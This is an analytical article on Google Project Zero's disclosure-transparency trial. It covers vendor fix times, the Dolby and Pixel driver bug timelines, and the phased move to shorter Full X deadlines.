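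A public deadline in 2024 might have forced the team to choose sooner. It would also have drawn attention to a flaw that nobody yet knew how to exploit, before the team had a fix it was happy with. The Foundation blames the delay on both the team's decision process and its lack of resources. A deadline could have helped with the decision process, but to address the lack of resources, the Foundation is asking the companies that run on PHP to pay for security work.

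## What the record shows since the trial began

If the trial is working, phone makers and other downstream companies should be shipping their suppliers' fixes sooner than before. Google Project Zero's two tracking pages are the obvious place to check. The 2025 page, last updated on 17 March 2026, lists 39 different reports from June to December, one of them twice. The 2026 page lists 107 reports up to 3 November.

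The median time vendors took to fix a bug fell from 75 days on the 2025 page to 42 days on the 2026 page, but most of that fall disappears in a fairer comparison.

### Why the median fell

On 25 August 2026, Project Zero sent Apple 14 reports about its image codecs. By 3 November, Apple had fixed four of them, two after 20 days and two after 62. The other ten were still open and within their deadline, so they don't count towards the median yet. Each of them will have taken at least 70 days to fix.

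This problem affects the whole 2026 page. Of its 107 reports, 44 were still open and within their deadline, and 56 dated from 25 August or later. A report that recent counts towards the median only if the vendor fixed it quickly.

A fairer comparison uses only reports at least 90 days old and counts the overdue ones among the slowest. The 2026 page has 46 such reports, with a median of 70.5 days. The same method gives a median of 76.5 days for 2025, so the fall is six days rather than 33.

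| | June to December 2025 | 2026, to 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 39 | 107 |
| Closed | 38 | 57 |
| Overdue | 1 | 6 |
| Open within the deadline | 0 | 44 |
| Median days to fix, closed reports | 75 | 42 |
| Median days to fix, reports at least 90 days old | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| Closed reports with first protected device "Unknown" | 19 | 46 |

The 2025 medians include a Samsung report that Project Zero closed after one day without giving a fix date. Leaving that report out raises each median by 1.5 days. The medians exclude a Pixel report that closed without any fix time.

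The mix of products could easily account for the remaining six days. Microsoft made 12 of the 37 fixes with a recorded time in 2025, and its median was 93.5 days. It made only two in 2026, which took 8 and 19 days. Project Zero also reported 14 bugs in the Linux kernel, FreeType and Oracle's VirtualBox that had closed by November, all within 36 days. None of those three products was on the 2025 page.

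Among vendors with several fixes in both years, the median fell for some and rose for others. Adobe's fell from 49 days to 42. The median for Samsung's phone division, leaving out the one-day entry, rose from 55.5 days to 75.5, with eight fixes in each year. Samsung also had an overdue report in 2026.

There is no comparison group either, because Project Zero applied the trial to all its reports from June 2025. The nearest substitute is an analysis by Schoen (2022), who found an average fix time of 61 days for 2019 to 2021. The average was 81 days for the fixes on the 2025 page and 48 days for those on the 2026 page. A change in the team's targets, which Schoen warned about, is a more likely explanation for these differences than the trial making vendors much slower and then faster.

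Even a real improvement in these times would be little evidence of progress toward the trial's main goal. For a component, the measured time ends when the upstream vendor has a fix, which is when the upstream patch gap begins. FreeType's developers fixed one bug on the day they received the report, but a phone maker could still have taken a year to ship the fix.

### The missing device dates

The column for the first device known to have the fix reads "Unknown" for 19 of the 38 closed reports from 2025 and for 46 of the 57 closed in 2026. This limits its use for following a fix all the way to a user's device, which Willis (2025) expected the trial's data to make easier.

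Of these 65 reports, 34 concern components that other companies ship. They include 16 reports to Adobe (nearly all about its toolkit for handling DNG photographs), five about the Linux kernel, and four each about FreeType and the PowerVR graphics processor. These are the products where an upstream patch gap would appear. The other 31 concern software from Apple, Samsung's phone division and Google's Pixel team, which deliver updates to their own customers.

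Project Zero found a device date for 29 closed reports. In 28 of them, it is the same as the date of the fix, usually because the vendor sends updates straight to users, as Microsoft and Oracle do. The only delay in either table is the 21 days before a Galaxy S24 Ultra received a fix for Samsung's image codecs. Samsung makes both the codecs and the phone, so the delay was within the company.

Some downstream companies may have shipped fixes within days even where the entry is "Unknown", but Project Zero would have to follow many products to find out. Without those dates, the column can't show whether the upstream patch gap has grown or shrunk. Dolby's decoder is the only supplier component with a date, and its wait of zero days reflects only ChromeOS.

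### The Dolby bug, date by date

Google Project Zero gave a fuller history of the Dolby bug in the account it published after its attack on the Pixel 9. The bug was listed on the day the trial began.

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the bug to Dolby | – | 0 |
| 29 July | The tracking page lists it | 33 | 33 |
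| 18 September | The first fixed copies go to ChromeOS | 51 | 84 |
| 8 October | Pixel receives the patch from Dolby | 20 | 104 |
| 15 October | Project Zero publishes the details | 7 | 111 |
| 12 November | Samsung ships the fix | 28 | 139 |
| 5 January 2026 | Pixel ships the fix | 54 | 193 |

For the 71 days between the listing and 8 October, the Pixel team could have known about the bug but had no patch to install or test. Dolby supplied its fix as a binary, a finished program without the source code. Pixel's engineers could have asked when it was coming and reserved time to test it, but they couldn't have written the fix themselves from a listing that gave only the decoder's name.

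Phone makers had one other option, which was to use the decoder less. Google's messaging app transcribes incoming audio automatically, so an attacker could reach the decoder without the user opening anything. Project Zero later recommended removing the decoder from this process, because incoming messages hardly ever use the formats it handles. A phone maker could in principle have done that in July, but it would have had to change a working feature because of a notice that omitted the bug's severity and how an attacker might reach it.

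After 8 October, early notice could no longer make much difference. The Pixel team had the patch by then, and the full technical details were published a week later. Pixel's update still didn't ship until 89 days after the team received the patch and 82 days after the details were published. Project Zero took about eight person-weeks to write the decoder half of the attack, so one skilled attacker starting from the published details could have finished that half well before the update.

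Project Zero thinks one likely cause was Dolby's advisory, which understated the danger. Dolby (2025) rated the bug Medium, at 6.7 out of 10, and suggested that an attacker might combine it with other known Pixel flaws. Project Zero had told Dolby that the bug was highly exploitable. It objects that the bug alone lets an attacker run code inside the decoder's sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain such an attack. The attacker would need a second bug to get out, as in almost all modern attacks.

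Android rated the bug Moderate under its rules, while Samsung rated it Critical and shipped its fix 54 days before Pixel did. Project Zero doesn't say when Samsung received the patch, so the rating may not explain the whole difference. Android has since changed its rules so that future bugs of this type will be rated Critical. If misjudged severity was the main problem, a notice with no severity rating probably couldn't have corrected it.

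In its advisory, Dolby also tells device makers to ask their Dolby representative about the latest version. A company that learned of the bug from the public tracking page would therefore still have needed to get the fix privately from Dolby.

### Two Pixel drivers

The second half of the Pixel 9 attack used a bug in the driver for BigWave, Google's own video hardware. Google wrote the driver and shipped the phone, so no outside supplier could delay the fix. Google still took 199 days to fix the bug, and 199 and 201 days to fix the two other BigWave bugs from that June.

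Here too, Project Zero blames a low rating. Android's rules would normally have rated the bug High, but they lowered it to Moderate because an attacker would first need some special access to the phone. The Dolby bug gave an attacker that access, because the decoder's sandbox could reach the BigWave driver. Together the two bugs gave an attacker full control of the phone, though each looked less urgent by itself. Google raised BigWave's rating to High on 18 September 2025, the day before Project Zero published the details, and shipped the fix in January.

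When the team tried to repeat the attack on a Pixel 10, it found that the phone had no BigWave driver but did have a driver for a different video chip, maintained by the same developers. Google Project Zero found a serious bug in that driver after a two-hour review and reported it on 24 November 2025. Google patched the bug 71 days later, in February's Pixel update (the tracking page gives 73 days). The researcher who reported it wrote that this was the first time Google had patched one of his Android driver bugs within 90 days.

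The two drivers are useful to compare because their bugs had the same security impact. Project Zero attributes the faster fix to better triage, the process of deciding how serious a report is and how soon to deal with it. Android rated the Pixel 10 bug High from the start. Project Zero doesn't credit the tracking page, and both bugs fell under the trial anyway. Public attention may have encouraged Android to change its triage, but by then Project Zero had also published the full BigWave details and shown how to use them.

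Pixel bugs still usually take longer than 71 days. Going by the dates on the page, two other Pixel 10 bugs reported that winter took 90 and 98 days. The two Pixel reports that closed in 2026 took 85 and 95 days, and another four were overdue in November.

### Shorter deadlines from November 2026

Project Zero changed the deadlines themselves on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich sets out three steps for the new Full X policy, under which the publication date no longer depends on a fix:

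- Full 90 applies from 13 November 2026.
- Full 60 applies from 2 February 2027.
- Full 30 applies from 3 January 2028.

The team had tried Full 90 in 2020, before it added 30 days for users to install fixes. Silvanovich now considers those 30 days useless against attackers. AI language models can work out a bug from its patch so quickly that the team assumes, as an approximation, that an attack can follow the patch immediately. Withholding the details for another month may therefore only give users a false sense of security.

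AI also helps attackers find bugs, which makes them more likely to find one that Project Zero has already reported. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared Google's Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, an older Google tool that tests a program with automatically generated code. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. Further experiments suggested the overlap could be about 60%. Attackers may not search as Google does, but the comparison makes it plausible that they would find many of the same bugs.

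Silvanovich's other reason is the number of reports. The team now finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over grace periods or whether a bug counts as fixed. The tracking page is consistent with this increase, since Project Zero filed more than half of the 2026 reports in the ten weeks before the November update.

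Full X removes the grace period and most other special cases. Bugs that attackers are already using fall under Google's separate policy, and Project Zero may publish sooner if others have made the details public or if the vendor asks it to. The team may still make rare exceptions for hardware flaws like Spectre. Severity doesn't affect the date, because a less severe bug is no harder for attackers to find.

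Before deciding on the policy, the team consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. The vendors worried most that an immediate change would reveal unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still improving their repair processes. They also worried that it would skew priorities and lead vendors to give up. Silvanovich accepted that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit, which is why the deadline will get shorter in stages.

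The tracking page suggests the vendors had reason to worry. Of the 46 reports from 2026 that were at least 90 days old, vendors fixed 37 within 90 days, but only 21 within 60 and 15 within 30. At that pace, Project Zero would have published more than half of these bugs unfixed under Full 60, and about two thirds under Full 30. Vendors will presumably speed up somewhat, since many plan their work around their deadline, but Samsung would need to cut its median fix time by more than half to meet Full 30.

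### Early notice under the new policy

Silvanovich's announcement doesn't mention Reporting Transparency, though the menu on the same web page still links to the tracking page. That page's 3 November update came ten days before the new policy, so it can't show whether any notices have followed under Full X.

Project Zero doesn't appear to have published any results from the trial. Willis had promised to monitor the trial's effects closely and share the findings. Silvanovich gives none, and Project Zero's FAQ gives success rates only up to the day the trial began. The team's blog posts since then cover attacks, testing tools and emergency fixes, but not the trial. Schoen had planned to update his analysis of fix times every year, and an update could have included such results, but no update appears among those posts.

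Full X could make the tracking page more informative. Project Zero will still record whether vendors have fixed its bugs, but a bug's fix status will no longer affect when the team publishes. Silvanovich expects this to let the team explain how users are protected without choosing between "fixed" and "not fixed". For the Dolby bug, the team could have reported that ChromeOS had the fix while Pixel and Samsung phones didn't.

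The shorter deadlines will also leave less time between any early notice and publication of the details. If a notice appears a week after the report, a downstream company has about 83 days to prepare under Full 90, 53 under Full 60 and 23 under Full 30. Attackers also get less time to search for the bug with only a product name. But given Dolby's actual repair times, Full 30 would have made the decoder bug's details public on 26 July 2025, 54 days before ChromeOS had a fix and 74 days before Pixel received one.
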